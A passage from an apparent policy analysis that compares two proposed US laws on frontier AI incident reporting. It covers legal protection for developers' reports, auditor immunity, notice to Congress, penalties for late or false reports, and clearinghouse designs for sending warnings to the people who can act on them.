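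The FRONTIER Act would create a different problem for victims. It would leave incident reports open to discovery but give verification organisations almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims' families could use a lab's report against the lab, but they would have to prove wilful misconduct to win a case against the organisation that approved its safeguards.

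**The information may sit unused.** An office can collect excellent reports and do nothing with them, and a firewall makes this harder to notice because fewer outsiders see the reports. Moran's bill partly guards against this by requiring notice of urgent reports to congressional leaders, but only to committee chairs and party leaders. When one party controls both chambers, eight of the ten recipients belong to that party, and they may not want to embarrass an administration of their own party.

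Officials can share a report more widely when its recipients cannot use it to punish anyone. Congress could also set a deadline for sending each serious warning to the agencies responsible for the threatened systems, and an inspector general could check whether those agencies responded.

### Designs between the two bills

Congress could separate the people who receive reports from the people who punish developers. The FRONTIER Act already partly does this, because the secretary of commerce issues emergency orders while attorneys general bring penalty cases. An amendment could keep developers' reports with the under secretary and the secretary, and forbid them to pass a report to an attorney general except to enforce an emergency order or prosecute a failure to report. The secretary could then suspend the model in the example at once, but an attorney general seeking to penalise the missing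 screening would need evidence from an audit or a whistleblower.

A collector outside the Commerce Department would give stronger separation, since the department also enforces export controls. NASA, which does not regulate pilots, collects their safety reports. But a collector with no power over AI models must pass urgent warnings to an agency that has it, and each transfer takes time and creates another copy of the report. A day's delay could matter much more for a model already in use than for a slippery runway.

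#### Losing protection

A law could withdraw protection from late or false reports, but Moran's bill does not. Under the bill, a developer that reported its March finding the following January could face daily penalties for the delay, but nobody could use the report to punish the developer for the missing screening.

Automatically removing protection after seven days would give labs a stronger reason to report on time, but a lab that missed the deadline might then stay silent, because reporting would bring both a late-filing penalty and the full consequences of whatever it reported. A gentler rule would keep the daily penalty and withdraw protection only if the government learned of the danger before the lab reported it. A late lab would then still have a reason to report, and that reason would grow as discovery became more likely. The cyber incident law of 2022 works in a similar way.

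False reports deserve harsher treatment, but early reports often contain honest mistakes. Moran's bill requires the secretary to design the rules for reports that companies file before they have all the facts, and it requires companies to add important information later. A lab should therefore keep its protection if it promptly corrects an error, but lose it if it knew a statement was false or deliberately left out a test it had to report.

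#### Adding auditors

Auditors make such a rule more effective because they might report a problem before the lab does. Suppose Congress combined Moran's protections with the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations. If the lab reported the dangerous capability and the missing screening first, its report would be protected, but if the verification organisation discovered them first, its findings could go to an attorney general without restriction. The lab would then have a reason to report quickly and completely, even failures it might otherwise hope nobody would notice.

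This would work only if the auditors were likely to find what the lab had left out. The FRONTIER Act would give them access to unredacted records, staff and systems, which is far more than most outside testers get today. But the developer would choose and pay its own verification organisation. The bill's licensing rules are meant to limit this conflict of interest, as is an annual review of the industry's independence by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The under secretary could also order extra assessments. Assigning auditors at random would be a stronger safeguard, though few organisations may be capable of the work at first.

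#### Sending different people different parts

Two proposals from 2024 focus on getting reports to people who can use them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and colleagues, proposes an information clearinghouse. Whoever discovers a dangerous capability reports it to a coordinator, through a compulsory or voluntary channel. The coordinator passes important reports to "defenders", such as government agencies and companies that can analyse the threat and respond. Security researchers similarly report software flaws in private so that someone can fix them before attackers learn of them.

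In the example, a coordinator could tell companies that make synthetic DNA which kinds of orders now need closer screening. Those companies would not need to know who built the model, but the officials deciding whether to suspend it would. A clearinghouse can therefore reduce the conflict between anonymity and usefulness by sending many defenders an anonymous warning and a few officials a report that names the developer.

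*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) similarly proposes that developers report safety information to governments, other developers and independent experts, with the content depending on the recipient. Another lab might receive the method of the biological test so that it could check its own model. An outside biologist might receive enough of the results to judge whether the help was real. Only the government would need to know about the 20 days without screening.

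Dividing a report this way reduces the harm from rivals and publicity and limits how much any single leak reveals. But it does not stop the government from using its own version, the fullest one, against the developer, so a clearinghouse would still need a use restriction like Moran's. It would also need enough expert staff to decide quickly who should receive what. If a coordinator wrongly judged the biological finding to be minor, the DNA companies would never hear about it, and the wall would make it harder for outsiders to catch the mistake. Moran's notice to congressional leaders is one check on such errors, and letting the reporting lab appeal to a second agency would be another.
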